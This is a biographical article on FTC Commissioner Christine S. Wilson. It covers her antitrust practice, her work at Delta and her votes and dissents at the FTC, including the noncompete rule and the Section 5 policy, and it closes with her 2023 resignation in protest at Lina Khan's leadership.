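# Christine S. Wilson: antitrust lawyer, Delta executive and FTC Commissioner

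## Career before the Commission, 1991 to 2018

Christine S. Wilson is an American antitrust lawyer who served as a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from September 26, 2018 to March 31, 2023. Before that, she had spent 23 years in practice, much of it guiding corporate mergers through government review. She resigned in protest at FTC chair Lina Khan's leadership and later became head of US antitrust at the law firm Freshfields.

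### What the FTC does

The FTC enforces two kinds of civil law. Antitrust law targets monopolies, cartels and mergers that harm competition, and consumer protection law covers deception and other unfair treatment of customers. Five commissioners, serving staggered seven-year terms, vote on cases and rules. According to Reuters' *White House nominates Wilson, Phillips to FTC*, no more than three can come from one party, and the agency shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice.

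Merger review is the part of this work that matters most for Wilson's career. Companies planning a large merger must notify both agencies and then wait, usually thirty days, before closing the deal. The agencies first settle which of them will review it, because neither may open an investigation until the other agrees (FTC, 2002). If the reviewing agency still has doubts when the thirty days run out, it issues a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait. The agency eventually allows the merger, accepts conditions such as the sale of a factory, or sues to block it.

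Wilson's generation of antitrust lawyers learned to judge mergers by the consumer welfare standard, meaning by their effect on consumers through prices, output, quality and innovation. Under this standard, a company's size alone is not an offense, and cost savings that reach customers count in a merger's favor. Critics, including Khan, think the standard is too narrow to catch harm to workers, suppliers and smaller rivals.

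### Education and first jobs

Wilson took her B.A. at the University of Florida in 1991 and her law degree at Georgetown in 1995. In the questionnaire that she completed for the Senate Commerce Committee in 2018, she gave these dates for her work in the field:

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1993–1994 | Research assistant to Professor Steven Salop, Georgetown |
| 1994 | Law clerk, FTC Bureau of Competition |
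| 1995–2000 | Law clerk, then associate, Collier, Shannon, Rill & Scott |
| 2000–2001 | Senior associate, Howrey, Simon, Arnold & White |
| 2001–2002 | Chief of staff to FTC Chairman Timothy Muris |
| 2003–2004 | Consultant to Muris at the FTC |
| 2004 | Consultant to Howrey |
| 2004–2011 | Partner, O'Melveny & Myers |
| 2011–2016 | Partner, Kirkland & Ellis |
| 2016–February 1, 2018 | Senior vice president, Delta Air Lines |

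In *Prepared Statement of Christine S. Wilson, Nominee for Commissioner, Federal Trade Commission*, Wilson traced her views to a three-week trip through Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union in 1984, when she was in high school. She remembered long lines and empty shelves, and said she came home "an ardent advocate for personal liberty and market economies." The story is tidy, and a nominee has reason to tell it that way. But the mentors she went on to name do appear in her employment history, and they explain more about the kind of lawyer she became than the trip does.

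As an undergraduate at Florida, Wilson took Roger Blair's graduate-level class on antitrust law and economics, and she credits him with showing her that the field could be a career. At Georgetown she worked for Salop, an antitrust economist, and then spent part of 1994 at the Bureau of Competition, the FTC division that investigates mergers and monopolies.

In 1995 she joined the firm of James F. Rill, who had run the Department of Justice's Antitrust Division under President George H. W. Bush. Antitrust was still largely a male field. In MLex's *Wilson reflects on uplifting women lawyers in antitrust field* (2019), she recalls feeling like an "invader".

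Her best-documented work of these years was for the International Competition Policy Advisory Committee. Attorney General Janet Reno had commissioned it to study competition law across borders, where one merger or cartel can fall under the laws of many countries. Rill co-chaired the committee, and Wilson was his special assistant. When she later moved to the FTC, the agency announced that she had advised Rill on developing and drafting the committee's final recommendations. This was substantial work for an associate a few years out of law school. Her interest in the subject continued, and from about 2007 to 2009 she advised the US government on its part in the International Competition Network, a forum where competition agencies compare their methods.

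### Chief of staff to Timothy Muris

Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001. He had run both of its enforcement bureaus in the 1980s and arrived with plans for the agency. He hired Wilson from Howrey, at first as executive assistant, to oversee "a range of antitrust and consumer protection matters" on his behalf. Wilson has called the job the most important experience of her professional life before 2018.

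The Department of Justice's *Timothy J. Muris Biography* lists the main items on his agenda as FTC chairman: a renewed emphasis on the overlap between antitrust and intellectual property, far more attention to competition in health care, more cases before the agency's own administrative judges, and advocacy for markets over regulation in many industries. Response Magazine's *Muris Unveils 'Privacy Agenda' Stressing Expanded Enforcement* (2001) covered his plan to increase privacy resources by 50 percent and create a national "do-not-call" list for people who did not want telemarketing calls. The FTC also planned to look for harmful mergers that fell outside the notification rules and to speed up its review of those that were notified.

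An attempt to speed up clearance, the process for deciding which agency investigates a case, led to the biggest political fight of Wilson's time as chief of staff. Muris (2005), in *Comments on the FTC-DOJ Clearance Process*, recalled that the FTC and the Department of Justice had quarreled over about ten cases a year in the 1980s and 83 a year between 1990 and 2001. When he took office, they had been deadlocked for a year over who should investigate online music. The agencies had divided cases by past experience, with the odd result that the FTC handled cars and the Department handled trucks. On March 5, 2002, Muris and Charles James, the head of the Antitrust Division, announced an agreement that divided cases by industry. The FTC got energy, health care, pharmaceuticals and computer hardware, among others, and the Department got media, telecommunications, software and transportation.

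According to Muris, the agencies had been contesting about 15 percent of requests to review notified mergers, and they contested none during the agreement. The agreement lasted eleven weeks. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the subcommittee that set the Justice Department's budget, objected to it. In the Department of Justice's *Statement by Charles A. James Regarding DOJ/FTC Clearance Agreement* (2002), James defended the policy but abandoned it, citing "the prospect of budgetary consequences for the entire Justice Department." Mozelle Thompson, a Democratic commissioner, had also opposed the deal. Eleven former agency heads, including Rill, had signed a letter supporting the effort, but Muris later called the letter tepid and said that some of them would not endorse the actual split of industries.

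It is hard to say how much of this was Wilson's doing. In his account, Muris credits a mediator, four outside lawyers and several colleagues, including the official who tracked the requests, but does not mention Wilson, his chief of staff. Wilson told the Senate in 2018 that she had learned from him the value of having a positive agenda to carry out instead of just reacting to events.

Her critics have tied her much more closely to Muris's record. When Wilson left the Commission, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants tougher regulation of large technology companies, reviewed that record in *An Exit Interview for FTC Commissioner Christine Wilson* (2023). The group accused her of hypocrisy because she had condemned Khan for activism and for going around Congress, after serving a chairman who did both. It also objected to two officials it called "Muris and Wilson's pick".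 J. Howard Beales, head of consumer protection, had argued in academic papers that cigarette advertisements had no link to teenage smoking, and David Scheffman, head of the Bureau of Economics, had testified for the tobacco industry.

Part of the charge is accurate. Muris was an active enforcer by the standards of his party. Tech Oversight Project's *Wilson Resignation* (2023), a longer dossier, quotes *The Wall Street Journal* in 2003 calling him "one of the most activist Bush Administration regulators", and lists a challenge to Nestlé's purchase of the ice-cream maker Dreyer's and a $215 million settlement with Citigroup over lending practices. Muris also does not dispute the point about Congress. He wrote that he chose not to consult it on the 2002 agreement because he expected Hollings to object, and that Congress had shown no interest when the agencies signed similar agreements earlier.

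The case against Wilson personally is much weaker. The group lists her as chief of staff from 2001 to 2004, but according to her own questionnaire from the year she was sworn in, she left the post in 2002 and came back as a consultant. Several of the group's exhibits are later than that. The FTC let R.J. Reynolds buy its tobacco rival Brown & Williamson in 2004. The White House signing of the do-not-call registry, recorded in a photograph published by the FCC, took place on June 27, 2003. The registry is the closest parallel to the quarrel with Khan, since a federal judge blocked it after ruling that Congress had not authorized it, and Congress then passed a law authorizing it. Antonin Scalia Law School's *Timothy J. Muris* credits Muris with creating the registry. The group's own dossier attributes the two appointments to Muris alone.

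### Merger work at O'Melveny and Kirkland

Wilson became a partner at O'Melveny & Myers in 2004. Muris left the FTC that August and joined the same firm, where they continued working together, now for companies with business before the agencies. According to Competition Policy International's *Christine Wilson*, a biography written early in her time at her next firm, Kirkland & Ellis, she obtained approval for complex global mergers, advised clients on pursuing commercial plans within antitrust law, and defended them in government investigations. The biography promotes her time as chief of staff as a source of "valuable insights to clients regarding enforcement issues." It names two matters, Verizon's acquisition of the telephone company MCI and the merger of Northwest Airlines with Delta.

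The airline merger is better documented in the public record. Delta was then the third largest American carrier, with 73 million passengers in 2007, and Northwest the fifth, with about 53 million. Their merger would create the largest airline in the world. Global Competition Review's *DoJ clears Delta/Northwest* (2008) lists Muris and Wilson among four O'Melveny partners acting for Northwest in the United States. Delta's lawyers included R. Hewitt Pate, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2004, when Muris still headed the FTC.

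In an airline merger review, the lawyers have to show the government that the deal will not harm passengers. Merging airlines stop competing on the routes they both fly, so reviewers check which other airlines serve each route. The lawyers also try to prove that the merger will produce savings. Compass Lexecon's *Delta Air Lines Acquisition of Northwest Airlines* says that Muris, Wilson, Pate and a colleague of Pate's retained the firm's economists for the review. Some of the firm's experts estimated the savings and how far they were "merger-specific", meaning that the airlines could not achieve them separately. A separate group of lawyers handled a private lawsuit that sought to stop the merger.

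The American Antitrust Institute (2008), a research group that favors stronger enforcement, argued that the airlines' dismal finances did not justify rushing the merger or giving it special treatment, because antitrust law still applies in a downturn. The Department of Justice (2008) closed its six-month investigation without conditions. It found that other airlines competed on the vast majority of the routes where the two overlapped, and that the merger would probably benefit consumers by reducing costs in airport operations, information technology and fleet planning. H. Stephen Harris, a lawyer at another firm, told Global Competition Review that the decision was noteworthy because it rested largely on predicted benefits and not only on route overlaps.

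This was a complete win for Wilson's clients and a clear example of consumer welfare reasoning. It is a poor guide to her individual skill because she was part of a large team and the Department warned that many of the facts behind its decision were confidential.

Wilson joined Kirkland in 2011, and the public record of her work there is mostly a list of clients. ProPublica's *Christine S. Wilson*, drawn from her financial disclosure, lists legal services for the drug makers Bristol-Myers Squibb, Teva and Boehringer Ingelheim, the investment firms Blackstone and New Mountain Capital, and several manufacturers and suppliers, including the packaged-ice company Reddy Ice. Her work for Bristol-Myers led to a conflict-of-interest dispute after she became a commissioner.

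Wilson told the Senate in her questionnaire that in the previous ten years she had helped an unnamed pharmaceutical client with a draft bill. It concerned when generic manufacturers could get samples of drugs whose sale is restricted by safety programs. Manufacturers need these samples to test their generic copies against the originals. Wilson did not say which side her client was on. She also helped an airline client with a draft bill on operational issues, and served on the antitrust committee of John McCain's presidential campaign in 2007 and 2008.

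In 2011 Wilson co-founded The Grapevine, a Washington network for women who work in competition and consumer protection, and she helped lead it until 2016. When the Senate asked her about clubs that restrict membership by sex, she explained that the network's mailings go only to women, though men occasionally come to the events.

### Delta Air Lines

Wilson joined Delta in August 2016 as senior vice president for legal, regulatory and international matters. Eight years earlier, she had helped Northwest merge into Delta. By her own description, she oversaw the regulatory and international groups and helped manage the law department.

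An airline needs such a person because governments decide much of what it may do. Treaties determine which foreign cities it can fly to, and antitrust agencies watch the alliances through which carriers share routes. Delta Air Lines' *Robert S. Rivkin* describes the duties of an executive who held a similarly titled post at the company. They covered government oversight in the United States and abroad, antitrust, and advocacy on aviation agreements, emissions and consumer rights. Rivkin was also deputy general counsel and oversaw litigation and employment law, so his job may have been broader than Wilson's. Delta Air Lines' *Delta Names Robert S. Rivkin Senior Vice President, Deputy General Counsel* (2013), which announced his appointment, called the job "a critical position".

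No single case or negotiation from Wilson's eighteen months at Delta stands out as the Northwest merger does. The job left her with financial ties to the company, including severance pay and stock. She told the Senate that she would forfeit the stock that had not vested when she left, would not use her Delta travel benefits while in office, and had signed an ethics agreement with the FTC. These ties were less of a concern than her work for drug companies at Kirkland, because the FTC has jurisdiction over drug companies but largely not over airlines.

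### Nomination and confirmation

By early 2018 the FTC had been operating for a year with two commissioners, acting chairman Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican, and Terrell McSweeny, a Democrat. On January 25 the White House sent the Senate four nominations, including Wilson's. President Trump had announced the other three the previous October: Joseph Simons as chairman, Noah Phillips, and the Democrat Rohit Chopra (LexBlog, 2018). Wilson already knew Simons because he had directed the Bureau of Competition while she was Muris's chief of staff, as Kelley Drye's *Christine Wilson Sworn in as FTC Commissioner Following Maureen Ohlhausen's Departure* noted.

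In the questionnaire, she named health care, cross-border trade and technology as the top three challenges facing the agency. She wrote that health care took 17.9 percent of GDP in 2017, and she wanted the FTC to keep studying how new rules and new ways of delivering care affect patients' choices. On trade, she worried about foreign fraudsters and cartels, and about governments that use competition law to favor "national champions" over American companies. She was more cautious on technology, asking the agency to use its research powers, such as hearings, workshops and compulsory industry studies, before settling its policy on data security or patents. Her list closely followed her mentors' interests, as health care and intellectual property had been priorities for Muris, and international competition law had been Rill's subject.

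The Senate Commerce Committee held its *Nomination Hearing* (2018) on February 14. In her prepared remarks, Wilson recalled that *The Washington Post* had mocked the FTC as the "National Nanny" in the 1970s. She borrowed a comparison from Muris, saying the agency should be the referee of markets and never a manager or star player in them. The senators were friendly, and WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission Update* (2018), the law firm's summary of the session, records no concerns from committee members about any nominee.

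In her answers to senators, Wilson said that the existing antitrust laws were broad and flexible enough to deal with the big technology companies. She saw no good reason why the FTC and the Department of Justice should face different legal tests when they ask a judge to halt a merger, and she was inclined to take such cases to federal court rather than to the FTC's own administrative judges. Businesses had an interest in this position because it makes the outcome depend less on which agency gets the case. But she did not oppose enforcement. She called transparency crucial when a senator asked about the companies that manage drug benefits for insurers, and she backed Simons's plan to review past mergers to check whether the FTC had judged them correctly. She also conceded that telemarketing technology had outpaced the do-not-call program.

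Thirteen days after Wilson left Delta, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, urged her and the other nominees to speak up for competition among airlines, even though the FTC lacked jurisdiction there. Phillips answered him, according to WilmerHale's account.

The Senate confirmed all the nominees on April 26, 2018, together with a second Democrat, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. Hunton's *FTC Nominees Confirmed by Senate* (2018) reported unanimous consent and Kelley Drye's *Senate Confirms Full Slate of New FTC Commissioners* reported a voice vote, but there was no roll call in either account. The other four took office within days or weeks, while Wilson had to wait because her seat was still occupied.

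The White House had nominated Wilson twice, once for the remainder of Ohlhausen's term, which ran until September 2018, and once for the seven years after that. Trump had chosen Ohlhausen for a judgeship on the US Court of Federal Claims, and Wilson was to replace her when she left. In her statement on the confirmations (FTC, 2018), Ohlhausen said that Wilson would take her seat "if I am so fortunate as to be confirmed". Ohlhausen was still at the Commission when her term ended on September 25, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reported Wilson's swearing-in the next day. All five commissioners were now Trump's appointees for the first time.

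## Work as FTC Commissioner, 2018 to 2023

An FTC commissioner's main power is a vote. Staff lawyers and economists investigate companies and negotiate with them, and the commissioners then decide by majority whether to sue, accept a settlement, propose a rule or issue a report. The chair also directs the staff and largely controls what comes up for a vote. The other four can publish their reasons, in a concurring statement if they voted yes with reservations or a dissenting statement if they voted no. Dissents are not legally binding, but companies fighting the FTC in court often quote them.

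Until January 2021, Wilson belonged to a three-member Republican majority under Simons, which needed her vote whenever the commission split along party lines. President Biden made Khan chair in June 2021, and Wilson spent the rest of her time at the agency in the minority. When Phillips left in October 2022, Wilson became the only Republican commissioner.

### Facebook

The Commission settled its largest privacy case in July 2019. The FTC had accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over who saw their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year. The FTC's previous record for a breach of one of its privacy orders was $22.5 million, from Google in 2012. The settlement also required Facebook to have a privacy committee on its board and required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify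 compliance regularly.

The vote was 3-2. Wilson, Simons and Phillips defended the settlement in a joint statement, arguing that a court would probably have awarded far less after years of litigation and that the FTC had to work with an old statute that Congress had not written with privacy in mind. The two Democrats dissented. Chopra objected that the deal left Facebook's business model alone and shielded its executives from liability, and Slaughter would have sued the company and Zuckerberg. The majority was more persuasive than the dissenters about the money but less so about the business model, since the order required Facebook to document and review its use of data but put few limits on how much it could collect.

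In a February 2020 speech, *A Defining Moment for Privacy*, Wilson urged Congress to close that gap by passing comprehensive federal privacy legislation. She was usually skeptical of regulation, but she reasoned that markets work badly when buyers lack information, and most people cannot tell what a company does with their data. She also wanted one national standard to replace the growing patchwork of state laws. A single standard would suit large companies as well as consumers.

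Wilson was much less willing to use antitrust law against Facebook. In December 2020 the FTC sued the company for illegally maintaining a monopoly in personal social networking, chiefly by buying Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. Simons joined the two Democrats to authorize the suit, and Wilson and Phillips voted no. Wilson dissented again when the FTC filed an amended complaint in August 2021. She objected that the agency had reviewed both purchases at the time and let them close, and that challenging them years later undermined the merger notification system. The statute behind that system allows later challenges, so her objection was more about policy than legal authority.

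In June 2021 Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint because the agency had barely supported its claim that Facebook held more than 60 percent of the market. He allowed an amended complaint to proceed in January 2022. After a trial in 2025, he ruled that November for the company, by then called Meta, finding that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time and that the FTC had not proved a current monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling favors the side Wilson took, but for a different reason than the one she gave.

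Her votes were consistent with her broader views on technology companies. In 2018, Wilson told senators in written answers that "it is market power, not size per se" that matters in antitrust, and that the FTC should leave alone companies that grow by offering better products. In a 2019 paper on "regulatory misadventures", she opposed reviving railroad-era economic regulation for digital markets.

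She was sometimes to the right of her Republican colleagues on mergers too. The Revolving Door Project's *Wilson’s Parting Shots Draw Attention To Her Actual Conflicts of Interest* (2023), an opinion piece by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, cites two cases from 2020 in which she cast the only vote against suing. One concerned a joint venture between the coal producers Peabody and Arch, and the other Procter & Gamble's purchase of the razor company Billie. A federal judge blocked the coal venture that September, and Procter & Gamble gave up on Billie soon after the FTC sued. The coal ruling is more telling because a court examined the evidence and agreed with the four commissioners she opposed.

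### The Bristol-Myers Squibb vote

In 2019 the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb wanted to buy Celgene for $74 billion. The FTC usually examines drug mergers by looking for overlaps, meaning diseases for which each company sells or is developing a treatment. The staff found only one overlap, in pills for moderate-to-severe psoriasis. Celgene sold Otezla, the most popular such pill in the United States, and Bristol-Myers was developing a rival. The companies agreed to sell Otezla to Amgen for $13.4 billion, which the FTC called the largest divestiture either antitrust agency had ever required.

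The Commission accepted the settlement on November 15, 2019, and Fierce Pharma reported that the 3-2 vote followed party lines. In her *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019), Wilson stressed that even the dissenters agreed that staff had found evidence of harm in only one market. She acknowledged that branded drug prices had risen much faster than other prices, but wrote that many of the causes lay outside the FTC's authority. Phillips agreed with her that the staff had investigated carefully.

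The Democrats doubted the method itself. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2019), Slaughter worried that counting product overlaps "does not fully capture all of the competitive consequences" of such mergers. A merger might, for example, reduce research into drugs that neither company has started to develop. Chopra pointed to the deal's tax benefits and its investors, noting that two-thirds of Bristol-Myers's 100 largest shareholders also owned stakes in Celgene. These are reasonable grounds for a longer investigation, but they would have been hard to turn into a lawsuit, because a judge would have asked for evidence of harm in a particular market, and the staff had found it only in psoriasis.

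Wilson had also represented Bristol-Myers on antitrust matters at Kirkland, according to Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers. The Revolving Door Project called her failure to recuse herself "a cut-and-dry ethics problem."

The standard federal ethics regulation, *5 CFR § 2635.502* (2021), restricts officials in matters involving anyone they have served as an attorney "within the last year". Wilson had left Kirkland more than three years before the vote. Officials should also consider any other circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to question their impartiality, but this is a judgment call rather than an automatic bar.

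Trump's ethics pledge for appointees was stricter. For two years after their appointment, it barred them from matters "directly and substantially related to my former employer or former clients". Wilson took office in September 2018, so the Celgene vote fell within that period. But the order defined a former client as one whom the appointee had personally served in the two years before appointment. In the financial disclosure that ProPublica published, Wilson's arrangements with Delta date from August 16, 2016, about two years and six weeks before her swearing-in. On those dates, Bristol-Myers fell just outside the definition. Wilson was confirmed in April 2018 but had to wait for Ohlhausen's seat. If she had taken office at her confirmation, any work she did for Bristol-Myers in her last months at Kirkland would have made it a former client.

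So the public facts do not establish that she broke a rule, although the ethics agreement Wilson signed before her confirmation could have required more than the general rules did. When Legal Dive asked about this in 2023, neither she nor the FTC responded before it published. The Revolving Door Project later describes her conflicts as "legal and yet still obviously problematic", which is a more defensible charge than the one it opens with. Wilson cast the deciding vote on a former client's $74 billion deal, and she could easily have given a short public explanation of why she could take part.

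Her recusal would not necessarily have led to a tougher outcome. It would have left the Commission tied 2-2, with no majority either to accept the settlement or to sue. The companies might then have tried to close the deal without selling Otezla.

The group's other conflict-of-interest charge is weaker. The group suggests that her years at Delta explain her October 2022 dissent from a proposal to regulate "junk fees", the extra charges that sellers add to an advertised price. But the FTC has little authority over airlines, and Wilson had opposed many of the new rules that Khan proposed, regardless of industry.

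### In the minority under Khan

Khan wanted to use powers the FTC had not used for decades, and to judge business conduct by more than its effect on consumers. Wilson objected in many dissents and speeches. In an April 2022 speech titled *Marxism and Critical Legal Studies Walk into the FTC*, she argued that Khan's allies went beyond wanting stronger enforcement and rejected the market-based assumptions of antitrust law. Her manner was very different from the one she had shown at her confirmation hearing. Bill Baer, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Obama, called her a "habitual naysayer", according to the Revolving Door Project.

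In June 2022 Wilson joined a unanimous vote to adopt a policy statement on the rebates that drug makers pay to pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug benefits for insurers, in return for steering patients away from cheaper drugs. She complained about its form, however, and at the previous meeting had said that policy statements give "the illusion of taking action", according to lawyers who follow the agency, writing on JD Supra. In February 2022 she and Phillips had voted against a proposed study of pharmacy benefit managers, and it failed 2-2. In June they joined a unanimous vote for a revised study.

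### Unfair methods of competition

The sharpest legal dispute was over Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition". The phrase covers whatever the other antitrust laws forbid, but the commissioners disagreed about how much further it goes. In 2015 the FTC had said it would apply Section 5 with consumer welfare in mind and would weigh a practice's harms against its benefits, much as courts do in other antitrust cases. Khan's majority withdrew that statement in July 2021, over the dissents of Wilson and Phillips.

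The FTC adopted the replacement on November 10, 2022, by a vote of 3-1. Under the new 16-page statement, the FTC would ask whether a company's conduct went beyond "competition on the merits", for example by being coercive, exploitative, collusive, abusive, deceptive or predatory. It would also ask whether the conduct tended to harm competitive conditions, but it would not need to prove actual harm in each case. The more plainly unfair the conduct looked, the less evidence of its effects the agency would require. Mergers that broke no other antitrust law could still be illegal.

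Wilson objected that no company could tell in advance what the policy prohibited. She described the test, in words quoted on JD Supra, as an "I know it when I see it" approach built on a list of bad-sounding adjectives. She also thought it left companies almost no way to defend a practice by showing its benefits. Once the FTC had labeled conduct unfair on its face, she wrote, the message to the company would be "Go directly to jail. Do not pass go." The law firm Morgan Lewis quoted that line in its advice to clients, *Federal Trade Commission Announces Expanded Enforcement Authority Under Section 5* (2022). *The FTC's UMC Policy Statement*, from ICLE, a research center that favors the consumer welfare standard, made a similar case and called the policy "untethered" from that standard.

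Khan replied to her directly in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, writing that the lack of a fixed list "follows Congress's design". In 1914, Congress had considered naming the forbidden tactics but decided against it because businesses would soon invent new ones. It left the FTC to fill in the meaning through cases and rules. The Sling's *The FTC’s Policy Statement on Section 5 and Christine Wilson’s Defense* went further and called the policy statement "coherent and modest", a return to what Congress and the Supreme Court had said before the consumer welfare standard took hold.

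Khan is right about the history, and the Supreme Court also said in 1972 that the FTC may go beyond the letter of the antitrust laws. But the courts have also supported Wilson's worry. Between 1980 and 1984, federal appeals courts threw out three FTC cases that relied on a broad reading of Section 5, partly because the agency had not given businesses a workable line between lawful and unlawful conduct, and it isn't clear that a list of adjectives gives them one.

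The agency uses policy statements to tell companies how it plans to read the law, but judges do not have to follow them. Republicans regained control of the FTC in 2025 and, as of that autumn, had not withdrawn this statement.

### Noncompete clauses

Eight weeks after the policy statement, on January 5, 2023, the majority applied its reading of Section 5 in a proposal to ban nearly all noncompete clauses, the contract terms that stop workers from joining or starting a rival business. The vote was again 3-1. The *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2023) cited research estimating that such clauses bind about one in five American workers. The majority argued that people who cannot leave for a competitor have less power to ask for a raise, that the clauses also hold down other workers' pay by keeping jobs from opening up, and that startups suffer if they cannot hire experienced people. The FTC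 estimated that a ban would raise wages by nearly $300 billion a year.

States had long regulated noncompetes, and most enforce them if their length and scope are reasonable. Wilson called the proposed ban "a radical departure from hundreds of years of legal precedent", as Sullivan & Cromwell reported. Under that precedent, a judge can treat an executive who knows trade secrets differently from a sandwich maker, a distinction that a general ban would mostly remove. She also found the evidence too thin for a rule covering the whole economy. Legal Dive quoted her doubting that "three unelected technocrats" had found the right answer when every earlier legal mind had supposedly missed it. That remark is more rhetoric than argument, because California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since the nineteenth century.

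Her legal objections turned out to matter more. American Action Forum's *Proposed FTC Rule Banning Noncompete Agreements Oversteps Agency Authority* quotes three of them:

- The FTC Act does not let the agency make rules about unfair methods of competition at all.
- Even if the Act is unclear, the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides an issue of such economic importance.
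- If Congress did give the FTC this power, it unconstitutionally handed over its own job of making law.

The FTC adopted a final rule by a 3-2 vote in April 2024, a year after Wilson left. That August, a federal judge in Texas set it aside nationwide before it took effect. She held that the FTC had no authority to issue substantive rules of this kind, which was Wilson's first objection, and that the agency had not justified so broad a ban. A judge in Florida also found the major questions argument persuasive. In July, however, a judge in Pennsylvania had concluded that the FTC probably did have the authority.

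No appeals court settled the disagreement. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under Republican control, dropped its appeals and accepted the end of the rule, saying it would challenge harmful noncompetes one at a time. This was close to what Wilson had wanted. It did not resolve how noncompetes affect wages, and none of the rulings showed that noncompetes are good for workers.

### Privacy rules and AI

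In August 2022 the FTC took a first step toward rules on "commercial surveillance", its term for the business of collecting and profiting from people's data. It voted 3-2 to publish a notice asking for public comments. Millar and Marshall, two lawyers who write about consumer protection, quote Phillips's complaint that the FTC was recasting itself "as a legislature".

Wilson's dissent had a different emphasis, because she agreed that consumers needed more protection. She had been asking for a national privacy standard since before the pandemic, and a bipartisan bill to create one, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, had just passed a House committee by a wide margin. She feared that the bill's opponents would use the FTC's project as an excuse to stop it. She also doubted that Khan would keep any rules within the agency's legal limits. The House never voted on the bill, in large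 part because of a dispute over whether it should override California's stricter law, and the FTC never proposed a rule.

She said little about artificial intelligence. In 2018 Senator Roger Wicker had asked her in writing whether the algorithms behind targeted advertising should be more transparent and whether outside auditors should check them. She gave the same noncommittal reply to both questions, promising to consult the staff and evaluate the issue.

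She took her clearest position when the FTC voted 4-1 on June 16, 2022, to release a report that Congress had ordered on whether AI could help combat online harms such as scams, fake reviews and disinformation. The report found that automated tools work fairly well where context does not matter, as with illegal goods for sale, but badly where it does. They misread language, repeat biases in their training data, and are easy to evade with typos or euphemisms. The report advised Congress to be very careful about requiring or relying on these tools.

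Wilson voted yes and wrote a concurring statement, while Phillips voted no. At the meeting she strongly supported the report's conclusion that Congress should avoid laws that require or pressure companies to use AI to detect harmful content. Her reservations were mostly about speech. The report treated "prebunking", or warning people about misinformation before they see it, as effective, and she worried about applying it to claims that might be false but that nobody could verify.

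According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, she and Phillips also jointly criticized the report for relying on academic articles and news stories, citing the FTC's own employees too often, and leaving out the views of the internet platforms. They also faulted it for judging AI tools by whether they remove all harmful content, without comparing the harm from what the tools miss with the time and money they save. Khan praised the staff for "extensive interviews with stakeholders" in her *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022), though she mentioned government partners and not platforms.

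## Resignation in 2023 and return to law practice

On February 14, 2023, less than six weeks after the FTC proposed to ban noncompetes, Wilson announced in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that she would soon resign. She sent President Biden her formal notice on March 2 and left on March 31, about two and a half years before her term ended.

She called this her "noisy exit", a phrase from her years of advising companies. Competitors often meet lawfully, for example at trade association events, but the conversation can turn to prices. Someone who stays, or leaves quietly, may later struggle to prove that they never joined a price-fixing deal. *Republican FTC Member Wilson Resigning Over Khan Policy* (Perlman, 2023) reports that Wilson used to tell clients to leave conspicuously, so that the others would remember the objection.

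The comparison fits Wilson's case only loosely, because she could already object publicly in her dissents and had done so many times. She explained that she had failed to change Khan's mind and that staying would give the majority "any further hint of legitimacy". The majority had also just blacked out parts of one of her dissents.

Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the three Democrats, said in *Statement of FTC Chair Lina M. Khan, Commissioner Rebecca K. Slaughter* that they respected Wilson's "devotion to her beliefs" and wished her well, but they answered none of the charges. Bedoya had joined the Commission in 2022, after Chopra left.

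### Legal limits and merger review

Wilson's broadest charge against Khan was "willful disregard" of the limits Congress had placed on the FTC and "defiance of legal precedent", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Commissioner Wilson to Resign from FTC, Leaving Three Democratic Commissioners* (2023). Her main examples were two measures she had already voted against: the policy statement on unfair methods of competition and the noncompete proposal. She wrote that the noncompete proposal defied *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court's 2022 decision on the major questions doctrine.

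Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called this "a complete misreading of the decision". In Public Citizen's *Republican FTC Commissioner Departs Over Agency Doing Its Job*, he accused Wilson of presenting policy differences as complaints about process. He was right that these were policy differences, and being outvoted on how to read a statute does not show that the agency acted lawlessly. But Wilson's view of the noncompete proposal held up better than his, since a federal judge later ruled that the FTC lacked the authority to issue the rule and set it aside.

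Her party has not settled on her narrow view of Section 5. Mark Meador, a Republican who joined the Commission in 2025, has described an ambitious plan for using its power over unfair methods of competition, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*.

Wilson also accused FTC leaders of using merger review to "impose a tax on all mergers", including harmless ones, through delay and uncertainty. In February 2021, for example, the agencies stopped granting "early termination", which had let companies close unproblematic deals before the thirty-day wait was over. Wilson had also dissented from a policy on requiring companies that settle a merger case to get the FTC's approval for certain later deals. She said Khan was now banning or restricting mergers "by fiat" after bills to do so had failed in Congress.

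The suspension of early termination began four months before Khan arrived, as a temporary response to a surge of filings, but it lasted until 2025. The Revolving Door Project argued in a Common Dreams opinion piece on Wilson's departure that the number of mergers had doubled in 2021 while the agency was short of staff.

The group also welcomed companies giving up on deals once the FTC started asking questions. Shell and Exxon had abandoned a $240 million pipeline venture after receiving a second request, and two New York hospitals had dropped a merger during an investigation. Here the group comes close to conceding Wilson's point, because a second request does not mean that the FTC has found any harm, and companies may abandon a good merger because it has become too expensive to defend.

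Wilson's complaint that the FTC brought fewer enforcement actions in 2021 was less convincing. The Revolving Door Project objected that she had counted by calendar year instead of the agency's usual fiscal year, which made Khan look worse, and that cases take months to prepare. Khan had also been chair for only half of 2021.

### Khan and the career staff

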